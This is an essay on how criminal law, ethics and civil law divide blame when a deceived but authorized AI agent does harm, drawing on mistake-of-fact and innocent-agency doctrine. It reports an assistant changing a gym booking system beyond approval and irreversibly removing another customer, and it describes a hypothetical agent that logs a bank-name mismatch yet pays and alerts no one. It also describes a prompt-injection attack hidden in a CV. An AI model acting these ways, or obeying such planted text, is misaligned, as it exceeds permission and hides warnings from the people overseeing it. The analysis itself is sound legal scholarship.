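# Assigning blame when an authorized AI agent acts on a false belief

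## What does criminal law separate when it asks who is to blame?

An AI agent is a computer system that uses tools to carry out tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to pay bills, answer customers and write software. An agent can do serious harm while acting within its authority if someone lies to it and it acts on the lie. Several parties are then involved: whoever told the lie, the company that trained the model, the company that built the service, and the firm that put it to work. Criminal law, ethics and civil law can give different answers about how to divide the blame among them.

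Criminal lawyers have long dealt with people who do harm under a false belief. They divide the question of blame into smaller questions and answer them in a fixed order.

### Conduct, mental state and defences

A woman leaves a café with a black umbrella she took from the stand. It belongs to another customer, and her own is still in the stand.

A court trying her for theft would begin with her conduct, or *actus reus*, which is what she did, regardless of what she believed or intended. She carried off another person's umbrella. Conduct must include a voluntary act, and the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, excludes reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis. If a running child had knocked the umbrella into her open bag, she would not have taken it.

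The next element is her mental state, the *mens rea*. Theft in England and Wales means dishonestly appropriating someone else's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. According to *Theft Act Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its lawyers, a person who believes she has a legal right to the property is not acting dishonestly. The woman thinks the umbrella is hers, so the prosecution fails at this step and she doesn't need a defence. An American court applied the same principle in *Wilson v. State* (1910), where the defendant and another man both claimed to own a bull. Taking property in the honest belief that one owns it is not larceny, because there is no felonious intent.

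Defences apply only when the conduct and the mental state are both present. Suppose instead that the woman knows the umbrella is the man's, and breaks it while driving off a dog that is attacking a child. She has damaged his property on purpose, but she offers a justification, which is that this was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Or suppose that a stranger with a knife orders her to steal the umbrella, and she obeys. She may offer an excuse, conceding that the act was wrong but saying that nobody can fairly blame her for it, or at least not much. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, illustrates the contrast with answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" A man who replies that he had to protect himself is justifying the blow. If he replies instead that an afternoon of goading made him lose his temper, he is excusing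 it.

The boundary between justification and excuse is less clear than these examples suggest. On the familiar account, a justified person denies having done wrong, and an excused person denies responsibility or culpability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives reasons to doubt both claims. Someone who injures an innocent bystander to prevent a much greater harm may be justified and still have wronged the bystander. Someone who gives in to a threat at gunpoint was thinking clearly, and asks only that others expect no more of her than of anyone else in her place. The dispute doesn't change the order of the questions, because justifications and excuses both follow an admission or a finding that the defendant committed the offence, as Ferzan (2011) explains in *Justification and Excuse*.

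The order also determines who has to prove what. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes answerability, having something to answer for, from liability, having no adequate answer. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove the act and the mental state beyond reasonable doubt before the defendant has anything to answer for. She must then produce some evidence of a defence, and the prosecution has to disprove that defence. In ordinary life, people can expect an explanation sooner, as the man in the café can when he sees someone leaving with his umbrella.

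Some statutes work more like the café example than the usual trial. Under Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the prosecution proves possession, and the accused can escape conviction by proving that she did not know, suspect or have reason to suspect what she was carrying. Legislators like this arrangement because acts are often easier to prove than states of mind. Critics object that it erodes the presumption of innocence. Duff replies that defendants who plead self-defence must already produce evidence for it, though he grants that a criminal court can reasonably demand less of people than their neighbours do.

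### How guilty a mind?

Offences differ in the mental state they require, and the *Model Penal Code* has four levels. The woman acts purposely, or intentionally, if the result is her conscious object, as when she wants the man's umbrella and takes it. She acts knowingly if she is aware that the umbrella is his or, where the offence concerns a result, that the result is practically certain to follow. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when she notices that the handle feels wrong, thinks the umbrella may well be somebody else's, and takes it anyway because of the rain. She acts negligently if she should have been aware of such a risk but was not, perhaps because she never glanced at the large name tag. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

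Recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless person is aware of the risk. Where a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough to convict. Some theorists would keep negligence out of criminal law altogether, because they think nobody is culpable for a risk she never noticed. Others answer that people sometimes fail to notice a risk because they are arrogant or do not care, and that this makes them culpable enough for criminal liability.

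Willful blindness, which is harder to classify, means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding finding it out, as the woman would if she saw the name tag and avoided turning it over. American prosecutors can use it to establish a guilty mental state, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability and generative AI. The Code similarly treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. A sincere belief, even a foolish one, therefore defeats a charge that requires knowledge, but it may not defeat one that requires only negligence.

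A few offences require no guilty mind. Under a British drugs statute of 1964, a person who reasonably believed the powder in his pocket was baking powder was guilty if it was a scheduled drug. Duff calls this unjust, and the Code largely confines such liability to minor violations and to other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it.

### Permission is a separate question

None of this settles whether the woman had permission. Where permission enters the legal analysis depends on the offence. In English law, the prosecution must prove the absence of consent in a sexual assault case, whereas consent to a punch is a matter of defence. In theft, a taking can count as an appropriation even if the owner consented. The CPS cites a taxi driver whose passenger, a tourist with little English, let him take money from a wallet. He took far more than the fare, and the courts held him guilty of theft.

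Since permission shifts in this way, it is safer to ask directly whether someone entitled to permit the act did so. Whether an act was authorized doesn't determine whether it did harm. If the man lends the woman his umbrella and catches a chill walking home, her act did harm even though he authorized it. If she borrows it for two minutes without asking and puts it back undamaged, she does no harm but still acts without authorization. Having the means to act is not permission either. A cloakroom attendant, for example, can reach every guest's umbrella but may not take any of them home.

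Permission for a task often doesn't cover every act an AI agent takes to complete it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, commented on a press report about an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. According to ASD (2026), the assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had asked for the bookings but had not explicitly approved this way of getting them.

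### Blame, guilt and liability

Moral blame is a judgement that people make of one another. It usually depends on control and knowledge: whether the woman could have avoided taking the wrong umbrella, and whether she knew or should have known whose it was. Its use is to call her to account and to criticize her if she has no good answer. Criminal guilt is a court's finding. It condemns the offender publicly and opens the way to punishment, though philosophers disagree on whether the main point is to punish, to call offenders to account or to prevent crime. Civil liability exists chiefly to make good a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a neat test for the difference. An award of damages can succeed even if it leaves the defendant no worse off than before, because the victim has recovered the loss. A punishment that leaves the offender no worse off has failed. (Civil courts do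 sometimes punish, by awarding exemplary damages.)

The case of the honest umbrella-taker shows the difference between moral blame, criminal guilt and civil liability. If she was careful, she is neither blameworthy nor guilty. If she was careless, she deserves some criticism but is still not a thief. In either case she must return the umbrella, and if she has left it on a bus she may have to pay for it. English civil law calls her act conversion, which means dealing with goods in a way inconsistent with the owner's rights. Liability is strict, and in the 1870s courts imposed it on people who had bought cotton in good faith. Conversion covers tangible goods but not bank balances, so the victim of a misdirected bank transfer needs some other claim.

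### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent cannot be a defendant in any of these proceedings. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out that current law treats AI as property, without rights or duties, and argue that courts should trace culpability through the system to the people and companies behind it. But Just Security's guide warns of cases with victims and no obvious person to punish, because most offences require knowledge or purpose and the system's behaviour may have surprised everyone involved. What the agent "believed", meaning what it treated as true when choosing its actions, still matters as evidence, whether or not the machine really believes anything.

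Agents are exposed to deception because they read text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction or a fact. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the system does so. This works because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between commands and material to be examined. Database engineers fixed a similar weakness, SQL injection, by making their software keep the two separate. David C doubts that anyone can do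 the same for language models and advises builders to limit what a deceived system can do.

Many security writers use "prompt injection" only for planted instructions. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's objection that an attack on a coding agent was not a classic prompt injection, since the agent had followed no malicious instruction from the website. He called it a "confused environment attack". A forged letter that contains a false statement but no command is a borderline case, and counts as prompt injection only if the term covers false facts as well as false orders.

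Four parties recur in these cases. The developer trains and supplies the model. The deployer builds the model into a service and decides what the model can do in it. The user, a person or firm, gives the agent its task and access to accounts or data. The attacker causes the agent's false belief in order to bring about the harmful act. One company can be both developer and deployer, and a firm that builds an agent for its own use is both deployer and user.

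### A forged change of bank details

In an invented case, a small manufacturer (the user) subscribes to an invoice service that a software firm (the deployer) built on a language model from an AI company (the developer). The manufacturer lets the service's AI agent pay suppliers up to £50,000. The service has a setting that requires an employee to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. An attacker emails a forged notice that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. The agent pays £40,000 into the new account, which belongs to the attacker, and the supplier goes unpaid.

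In variant A, the forgery is flawless, the approval setting is on, and the employee who checks the notice accepts it. Variant B begins the same way, but before paying, the agent records in its log that the name on the account does not match the supplier's. It pays anyway and alerts no one. In variant C, the forgery is again flawless, but the manufacturer had switched off the approval setting, so no employee checks the notice. The authorization column below lists the permissions in place on the day, without settling whether a permission based on a lie is valid.

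| Variant | Act | Authorization | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flawless forgery | Agent pays £40,000 into the thief's account | Payment is within the £50,000 limit; an employee approved the new details | Agent treats the account as the supplier's |
| B: mismatch in the log | The same | The same as in A | Agent treats the account as the supplier's, despite the mismatch in its own log |
| C: approval switched off | The same | Payment is within the £50,000 limit; the user's settings required no approval of new details | Agent treats the account as the supplier's |

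## Does a mistake have to be reasonable to excuse?

In variant A of the invoice case, an employee examines a flawless forgery and approves it. Suppose instead that the forgery was crude, with the supplier's name misspelled, and that he approved it because he was in a hurry to get to lunch. He is not a thief in either version, because he sincerely thinks he is paying a supplier. A court trying him for theft would treat the misspelling only as a reason to doubt his sincerity.

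Courts are often less forgiving when a mistaken person uses force. Suppose a man posing as a police officer phones a shopping centre guard and tells her that a tall, bearded man in a green jacket by the fountain has a gun and is about to start shooting. The man in the green jacket is actually waiting for his wife. When he reaches into a pocket for his phone, the guard throws him to the floor and breaks his wrist.

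A careful guard and a careless one could both fall for this lie. The careful guard rings the police station's listed number, where the caller's accomplice confirms the story, and she checks the man against the description before she acts. The careless guard does neither and throws down a short, clean-shaven man who doesn't fit the description. Both sincerely believe they are stopping a gunman.

### Mistakes that cancel the mental state

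The employee's mistake prevents the prosecution from proving an element of the offence. Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a chapter in an online law casebook, calls this a failure of proof defence. Section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code* likewise makes a mistake of fact a defence if it negates the mental state that the offence requires, so the care a person must take depends on the charge. Any sincere mistake defeats a charge that requires knowledge, but not always one that requires only recklessness or negligence.

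The Code makes an exception for people who thought they were committing a different crime. A court can still convict a courier who carries cocaine believing it is a parcel of stolen watches, but only at the grade of the offence he thought he was committing.

English judges took most of a century to reach a similar position. Martha Tolson's husband went missing in December 1881, and she heard that he had been on a ship lost at sea. Some years later, believing herself a widow, she remarried, and after eleven months her first husband turned up. In *R v Tolson* (1889), the judges quashed her conviction for bigamy by nine votes to five, because she had reasonable grounds for thinking him dead. They had to interpret a statute that mentioned no mental state. It allowed remarriage after seven years' absence, and she had not waited that long. The majority nevertheless assumed that Parliament had left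 in place the ordinary common law defence of an honest and reasonable belief in facts that would have made the act innocent. Within days, a member of the House of Lords complained that the ruling had materially altered the law of bigamy.

For decades lawyers treated "honest and reasonable" as a single requirement. The House of Lords separated the two in *DPP v Morgan* (1975). In 1973 William Morgan brought three men to his house, where they had intercourse with his wife while she struggled and screamed. They said that Morgan had deceived them by telling them her resistance would be a pretence. The trial judge directed the jury that a belief in consent had to be reasonable, and the jury convicted.

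The Lords held by three to two that the direction was wrong. At the time, rape required an intention to have intercourse without consent, or recklessness about whether there was consent. Lord Hailsham reasoned that a man who honestly believes the woman consents has no such intention, whatever his grounds, so those grounds matter only as evidence of whether he believed it. The Lords still upheld the convictions because, according to CaseMine's summary, the misdirection had done no harm.

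The Lords applied the same reasoning to mistakes about a young person's age, first in *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000) and then in *R v K* (2001). Parliament disagreed about sexual consent, and since 2004 a belief in consent has had to be reasonable. Critics of *Morgan* had argued that asking takes a man almost no effort, while a mistake gravely harms someone else. That argument applies wherever a person could easily check and someone else will suffer if he is wrong, because it doesn't depend on the definition of rape.

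### Self-defence on false facts

The guards' mistake is different from the employee's. The guards meant to throw the man down and knew it would hurt him. They were wrong only in believing there was a danger that would have made the force lawful. Until the early 1980s, English courts required such a belief to be reasonable.

The change came in *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983). Gladstone Williams was on a bus when he saw a man he thought was attacking a youth in the street. He got off and punched the man, who had in fact caught the youth robbing a woman. The man falsely claimed to be a police officer and could not produce a warrant card. A jury convicted Williams of assault after hearing that his belief needed reasonable grounds.

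Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, quashed the conviction. He reasoned that assault means using unlawful force, so a man who thinks he is preventing a crime does not intend to use *unlawful* force. On this reasoning, a mistake about justification cancels the mental state the offence requires, as in *Morgan*.

That argument depends heavily on the word "unlawfully". The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith (1989), in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*, accepted the result in *Williams*. But in discussing another case he observed that "unlawfully" in the definition of an offence means only that the general defences apply, not what those defences require. If so, the word cannot settle whether a mistaken defender needs reasonable grounds, and the judges made a policy choice.

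The Privy Council, Jamaica's final court of appeal, soon applied the rule to murder in *Beckford v The Queen* (1987). A police officer had killed a man he said he believed was a dangerous gunman firing at the police. The trial judge told the jury that the belief had to be reasonable, but the Privy Council held that an honest belief was enough. Lord Griffiths acknowledged the fear that this would let too many spurious claims succeed, but said it had not done so in England.

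Parliament put the rule into statute in 2008. *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* (Lloyd-Jones and Stephens, 2023) describes it as having two parts, a trigger and a response. The jury asks what the defendant genuinely believed was happening, and whether her force was reasonable if the facts were as she believed. Both guards would probably be acquitted of throwing the man to the floor, since that is a moderate response to an armed man. Neither could rely on her belief to excuse kicking him once he lay still with his hands empty. The careless guard's failure to check the description still counts against her as evidence, because jurors are less likely to accept that somebody held an absurd belief. A defendant cannot rely on a mistake caused by voluntary drinking or drug-taking.

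Under the *Model Penal Code*, the outcome depends on the charge. Section 3.04 allows a person to use force that she believes is immediately necessary to protect herself against unlawful force, and a neighbouring section has a similar rule for protecting others. Section 3.09 removes the defence if she was reckless or negligent in forming that belief, but only for offences that recklessness or negligence is enough to prove. If the careless guard killed the man, she could be guilty of negligent homicide but not of murder. If she only broke his wrist, she might be guilty of nothing, because the Code punishes negligent injury only when it is caused with a deadly weapon. If she realized that the call might well be a hoax and went ahead anyway, she would be reckless, which is enough for simple assault.

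New York's legislators borrowed from the Code but kept an older requirement. Their statute lets a person use force only if she "reasonably believes" it necessary. *People v Goetz* (1986) depended on the word "reasonably". Bernhard Goetz shot and wounded four youths on a subway train after one or two of them approached him and asked for five dollars. The prosecutor told the grand jury to consider how a reasonable man in Goetz's situation would have seen things. The lower courts thought this was an error because, in their view, the belief had only to seem reasonable to Goetz himself. They dismissed the charges of attempted murder and assault.

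Chief Judge Wachtler reinstated the charges in *People v. Goetz*. He traced the objective standard to an 1829 statute and an 1849 decision, and refused to let individuals set their own standards for using force. The test is what a reasonable person would believe in the defendant's situation, with his relevant knowledge and experience. But in New York a careless mistake forfeits the whole defence, so the careless guard would be guilty of intentional assault, as if she had attacked the man out of spite.

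A jury can be lenient even under a strict rule. In 1987 a jury acquitted Goetz of everything except a weapons charge. In 1996 a civil jury ordered him to pay $43 million to one of the four people he shot, who was left paralysed.

The table sets out how each set of rules would treat the guards if the man suffered only the broken wrist.

| Law | Careful guard | Careless guard |
|---|---|---|
| English criminal law | Not guilty | Not guilty, if her belief was genuine |
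| *Model Penal Code* | Not guilty | Guilty of simple assault if reckless; not guilty if merely negligent and unarmed |
| New York criminal law | Not guilty | Guilty of intentional assault |
| English civil law | Probably not liable | Liable for battery |

### Why the civil test is stricter

The last row comes from *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008). An officer shot a man dead during a raid on his home and was acquitted of murder. The man's family then sued. The New Law Journal reports that the chief constable admitted negligence and false imprisonment but denied battery, saying the officer had acted in self-defence.

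The House of Lords held that a person who mistakenly acts in self-defence can rely on his belief in a civil case only if it was reasonable. Lord Scott reasoned that a criminal court hesitates to punish an honest mistake, but a civil court has to decide between two people's rights, and an unreasonable belief is a poor ground for overriding someone else's right not to be attacked. The Lords left open whether even a reasonable mistake is enough.

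Police discipline has switched from one test to the other. In December 2015 an officer known as W80 shot Jermaine Baker, who was sitting in a car near a London court as part of a plot to free two prisoners. The officers believed from their briefings that the men in the car had guns. Baker had none, though there was an imitation firearm in the back. Prosecutors brought no charges. The police watchdog accepted that W80 honestly believed Baker was reaching for a gun, but thought the belief unreasonable and ordered a misconduct hearing. In 2023 the Supreme Court agreed with the watchdog that the civil test applied, under which a mistaken belief must be reasonable to excuse.

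A government-commissioned review, *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* (Godwin and Fulford, 2025), then recommended a return to the criminal test. Godwin and Fulford were concerned about the morale and recruitment of armed officers. Police chiefs had reported losing 583 of them since April 2019, a fall of 8.8 per cent. That decline began four years before the Supreme Court's ruling, so the ruling can explain at most part of it, and Godwin and Fulford acknowledge that the causes are complex.

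The government accepted their advice, and the test changed on 30 June 2026. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), decided to withdraw most pending cases that rested on the old test. The IOPC (2026) argued that it would be unfair to dismiss officers for something that was no longer misconduct. In August it dropped disciplinary proceedings against Sergeant Martyn Blake, who had shot Chris Kaba dead. A jury had acquitted Blake of murder in 2024.

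### Mistakes about the law, and about permission

Courts are stricter still about mistakes of law. Believing that the criminal law permits something it forbids is generally no defence, even for someone who tried to find out. If it were, people would benefit from knowing less about the law, and courts would have to apply whatever rules each defendant had imagined. Section 2.04 of the Code allows narrow exceptions, including for a law that had not been published or otherwise made reasonably available, and for reasonable reliance on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong, such as a court decision or an interpretation by the responsible public officer. The defendant has to prove the exception.

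A mistake about somebody's private rights can excuse, even though those rights depend on law. In *Thomas v The King*, a man married a divorced woman and later came to believe that her divorce had never become final. That would have made their marriage void and left him free to marry again, which he did. Her divorce was in fact final, but the High Court of Australia (1937) followed *Tolson* and held, by three to two, that his honest and reasonable belief was a defence to bigamy. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *R v Gould (John)* (1968), where the defendant wrongly believed that his earlier marriage had ended.

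In 1974 the same court quashed the conviction of David Smith, a tenant who had torn out floorboards and wall panels he had installed. They legally belonged to the landlord, but Smith thought they were his own, so he did not intend to damage another person's property.

A false belief that one has permission can therefore be a mistake of fact or a mistake of law. One way to tell which is to ask what would have to change to make the belief true. Suppose an engineer receives a forged email, apparently from a client, inviting him to log in to the client's server. His belief would be true if the client had really sent the invitation, so this is a mistake of fact. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access an offence only if the person knows that it is unauthorized, and the engineer does not know this. Now suppose that the client has refused him access, and he logs in anyway because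 he thinks that looking round a server is legal as long as he copies nothing. His belief would be true only if Parliament changed the law, so this is a mistake of law, and it is no defence.

For some offences, a mistaken belief about permission can excuse even if it is unreasonable. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, for example, someone who damages property has a lawful excuse if they honestly believed the owner had agreed.

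Mistakes about official powers are less likely to excuse. In *R v Fennell* (1971), a father used force against the police to free his son from an arrest that he thought unlawful. His defence failed because the arrest was lawful. As Smith explains, a person who resists an arrest he thinks unlawful bears the risk of being wrong. The court added that the father would have acted lawfully if he had genuinely but wrongly thought his son was in imminent danger of injury. Section 3.09 of the Code likewise denies the defence to people who misunderstand the law on when an arrest is legal.

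### Choosing not to find out

The excuse of honest mistake does not extend to willful blindness. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States after a stranger offered him $100 to do it. He noticed a hidden compartment, which held 110 pounds of marijuana, but did not look inside. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing and possessing the drug, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. Anthony Kennedy, one of the dissenting judges, objected that the trial judge should also have told the jury to acquit if the man actually believed there were no drugs in the car.

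The US Supreme Court tightened the test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case in which it drew on criminal law. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether the product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The Court held that negligence and recklessness are not enough, and that a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

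The careless guard is not willfully blind under this test, because she never suspected the caller. A guard would be willfully blind if she thought the story was probably a hoax and avoided ringing the station for fear of confirming it. That second guard would also struggle to rely on honest belief in England, since she did not really believe the man had a gun.

### Justified, or only excused?

The careful guard did everything she could and still broke an innocent man's wrist. Every rule in the table is likely to clear her, but theorists disagree about whether she was justified or only excused.

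George Fletcher, in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978), held that a reasonable but mistaken defender is excused but not justified. On his view, a person has no right to resist justified force. So if the careful guard were justified, a stranger's lie would have taken away the shopper's right to defend himself. Paul Robinson, in *Criminal Law Defenses* (1982), agreed that the mistaken defender is only excused, and based justification entirely on the facts.

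In 1850 a constable called Dadson shot a fleeing wood thief in the leg. The law then allowed such force only against felons. The thief was a felon because of his earlier convictions, but Dadson didn't know about them, and the judges upheld Dadson's conviction. On Robinson's theory the shooting was justified, though Dadson might be guilty of an attempt. Fletcher required both that the justifying facts exist and that the defender know them. Smith thought Dadson's conviction reasonable because the thief turned out to be a felon by pure chance, which made Dadson's conduct no better.

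Other theorists start from the information the defender had. Kent Greenawalt, in *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984), pointed out that people ordinarily call an act justified if it was the right choice on the information available. The guard's employer might well teach recruits to do exactly as she did, and it would be odd to add that she had acted wrongly. Greenawalt also doubted that criminal law could separate justification from excuse systematically. Marcia Baron, in *Justifications and Excuses* (2005), argued that a justification requires a reasonable belief but not a true one. On her account, the careful guard is justified and the careless guard is not. Fletcher holds that neither is justified and that only the careful guard has a good excuse.

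The label matters more to the man in the green jacket. Smith approached his position through the case of Stephen Waldorf, an innocent man whom two police officers shot and seriously injured in a London street in the early 1980s after mistaking him for an armed fugitive. The prosecution accepted that the mistake was genuine, and a jury acquitted the officers.

Smith then imagined an innocent man in the same danger who is carrying a shotgun. If the man takes the plain-clothes officers for criminals and fires first, he has the same defence as they do, and the result is "a gun-battle without crime or criminal". The case is harder if he knows that they are police officers making an honest mistake. Judges in Northern Ireland had suggested, without having to decide the point, that such a person is not allowed to resist. Fletcher's theory allows him to, because the officers are only excused. Smith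 agreed that the man should go free, however the officers' conduct is classified, because he thought the law should not convict an innocent man of murder for doing the only thing that could save his life.

Smith also pointed out that an innocent person whom the police reasonably suspect must submit to arrest, but it seems wrong that he should have to submit to being shot. The labels cannot explain this difference, since the statutes authorize arrests and reasonable force in much the same terms. Greenawalt and Baron can avoid the difficulty by accepting that both sides may be justified, since each acts reasonably on what he knows. But then bystanders can no longer decide whose side to take by asking who is justified.

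Suppose a colleague believes the careful guard and helps to hold the shopper down. If excuses are personal and the guard has only an excuse, the colleague seems to be guilty of assault. Smith called that kind of result outrageous and would judge each helper on the facts as the helper believed them to be. On his approach, a shopkeeper who recognizes the shopper as a harmless regular and helps to pin him down anyway is guilty, even if the guard was fully justified. For the same reason, the caller, who knew the truth from the start, cannot use the guard's innocence as a defense.

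### When is ignorance itself blameworthy?

A court that acquits the careless guard has not declared her blameless, and people who hear the story will probably think worse of her than of the careful guard. Philosophers disagree about whether that moral judgement is sound. Both guards were trying to save lives when they acted.

One answer is to blame the mistaken person for something they did earlier. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He did not know of the danger because he had not read the medical journal that described it. Smith called this failure a benighting act, meaning an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant when it matters. The doctor means well when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame, the blame has to start with his failure to read the journal.

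Whether the doctor's blame for skipping the journal issue extends to the injury is disputed. If the doctor is to blame only for skipping the issue, a second doctor who skipped it too but never treated such a baby is just as blameworthy. Most people find that hard to accept, although the two doctors differ only in luck.

The careful guard committed no benighting act, because she made the checks available to her. The careless guard committed one if, for example, she skipped the training session on hoax calls. If she attended every session and didn't think to check, her earlier fault is harder to identify.

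Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), used this difficulty to argue that ignorance is blameworthy much less often than people suppose. His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. Nobody directly controls what she is ignorant of, so she can be to blame for her ignorance only through some earlier act or omission that led to it.
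3. She is to blame for that earlier act or omission only if she knew it was wrong, or if she was to blame for not knowing, in which case the question moves further back.

The regress stops only when it reaches an act that the person believed at the time was wrong. Gideon Rosen defended a similar argument in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). A year later, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, he concluded that confident blame is hardly ever warranted. People seldom do what they clearly see to be wrong all things considered, and it is very hard for others to tell when they have.

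On this argument, the careless guard's blame depends on whether her ignorance began with a choice she knew was wrong. She is to blame for skipping the training if she thought "I really ought to go" at the time. But if she forgot about it, and her forgetting doesn't trace back to such a choice, she is as blameless as the careful guard. Someone who never takes safety seriously could therefore be less blameworthy than a conscientious person who once knowingly skipped a precaution.

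Critics deny that blame must always begin with awareness. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher described a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she fetches her children from school. A dispute there occupies her for hours, and she forgets about the dog, which collapses from the heat. She never chose to neglect it, and she need not have knowingly done wrong at any earlier point. Sher still thought her blameworthy, because she failed to notice something she should have noticed on the evidence she had, and because the failure came from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is.

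A defender of the regress argument can reply that the person did not choose those traits, so blaming her for them looks like blaming her for bad luck. In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), William FitzPatrick gave the more limited answer that people are to blame for their ignorance when it resulted from vices they exercised voluntarily, such as laziness or arrogance, and they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities.

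The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already allowed for individual ability in *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961). He asked whether the person failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether this person, with her own capacities, could have taken them. The careful guard took those precautions, so her mistake excuses her. The careless guard didn't, although looking at the man's face would have taken only a second. She probably could have looked, unless she was in the sixteenth hour of a double shift and too tired to think clearly. Hart's approach fits the guards better than the regress argument does, because noticing whether a man matches a description is an ordinary part of the job, and people can be good or bad at it without deciding to be.

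The same disagreement applies to the manager who switched off the approval setting in variant C. Switching it off resembles a benighting act, because it removed the step at which someone might have questioned the new bank details. If he knew that this was reckless and did it to save time, even Zimmerman can blame him. If he was tired of the alerts and never thought about fraud, Zimmerman could blame him only if he had knowingly done wrong at some earlier point. Hart could blame him as long as a reasonable manager would have left the setting on and this one was capable of seeing why.

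## Who answers when one party tricks another into doing harm?

In the shopping centre case, the guard broke the wrist of the man in the green jacket, and the hoax caller never touched him. If the guard was careful, she committed no offence. That makes it hard to prosecute the caller as an accomplice, because an accomplice helps or encourages somebody else's crime, and here there may have been no crime.

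### Committing an offence through someone else

Criminal law can hold the caller responsible through the doctrine of innocent agency. The court first identifies the conduct that would be an offence if the caller had done it himself, in this case throwing a harmless man to the floor. It then asks why the guard who did it is not guilty. She was deceived, but the doctrine also applies when the person who acts is a child or has a serious mental incapacity. The prosecution must then prove that the caller caused her to act and had the mental state the offence requires. If it does, the court treats her conduct as his, and he is guilty as a principal, meaning someone who commits the offence rather than helps with it.

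In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, even though she had never asked the boy to do anything.

Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person is accountable for another's conduct if, with the mental state that the offence requires, he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". The caller wanted the shopper hurt, so he is guilty of assault.

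A later human choice usually breaks the chain of causation. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife does not cause the stabbing if a customer decides to use it as a weapon. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), explained that a later choice has this effect when it is free, deliberate and informed. The guard chose to throw the man down, but the caller had made sure her choice was not informed.

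Courts disagree about whether every offence can be committed this way. Virginia courts do not apply the doctrine to rape. The English Court of Appeal was willing to apply it in *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975). It upheld the conviction of a husband who had made his wife submit to another man, but quashed the other man's conviction because he had believed she consented.

### Two killings in Virginia

On a May evening in 1983, Joseph Bailey and Gordon Murdock, who lived about two miles apart near Roanoke, cursed each other over citizens' band radio. Both were drunk. Murdock was also legally blind, and Bailey knew that he saw poorly and owned a handgun. Bailey insulted Murdock's hero, General Patton, and told Murdock to wait on his porch with the gun because Bailey was coming over in a blue and white car to hurt or kill him.

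Then Bailey called the police anonymously and said that Murdock was on the porch threatening to shoot anything that moved. Roanoke's police cars were blue and white too. When an officer told Murdock to leave the gun alone, he picked it up and fired. Three officers shot back. As he lay dying, Murdock said several times, "I didn't know you was the police."

A jury convicted Bailey of involuntary manslaughter and gave him six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. On appeal he argued that he had been at home and that he and the police had no common purpose. Chief Justice Carrico (1985), in *Bailey v. Com*, held that no common purpose was needed. Bailey had set out to harm Murdock and used the police to do it, so the officers were his innocent agents. The gunfire did not break the chain of causation, because the jury was entitled to find it foreseeable.

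Bailey's case is more complicated than the mother's in *Michael*, because he deceived both the officers and Murdock. The officers had heard false reports, but Murdock did shoot at them, and Bailey conceded that they fired in self-defence. Murdock's false belief that Bailey had arrived to kill him contributed at least as much to his death as the false reports did.

In a later Virginia case, the deceived person was also at fault. In January 1990 Lisa Gallimore ran into Keith Southern's house and said that three men had abducted his wife, who had gone off willingly with acquaintances. Southern's brother-in-law took a pistol, went looking for her, and stopped James Branscome, who was driving her car. Gallimore heard that someone was being held and still did not tell the truth. Southern joined his brother-in-law and took the gun. It went off in the scuffle that followed and killed Branscome.

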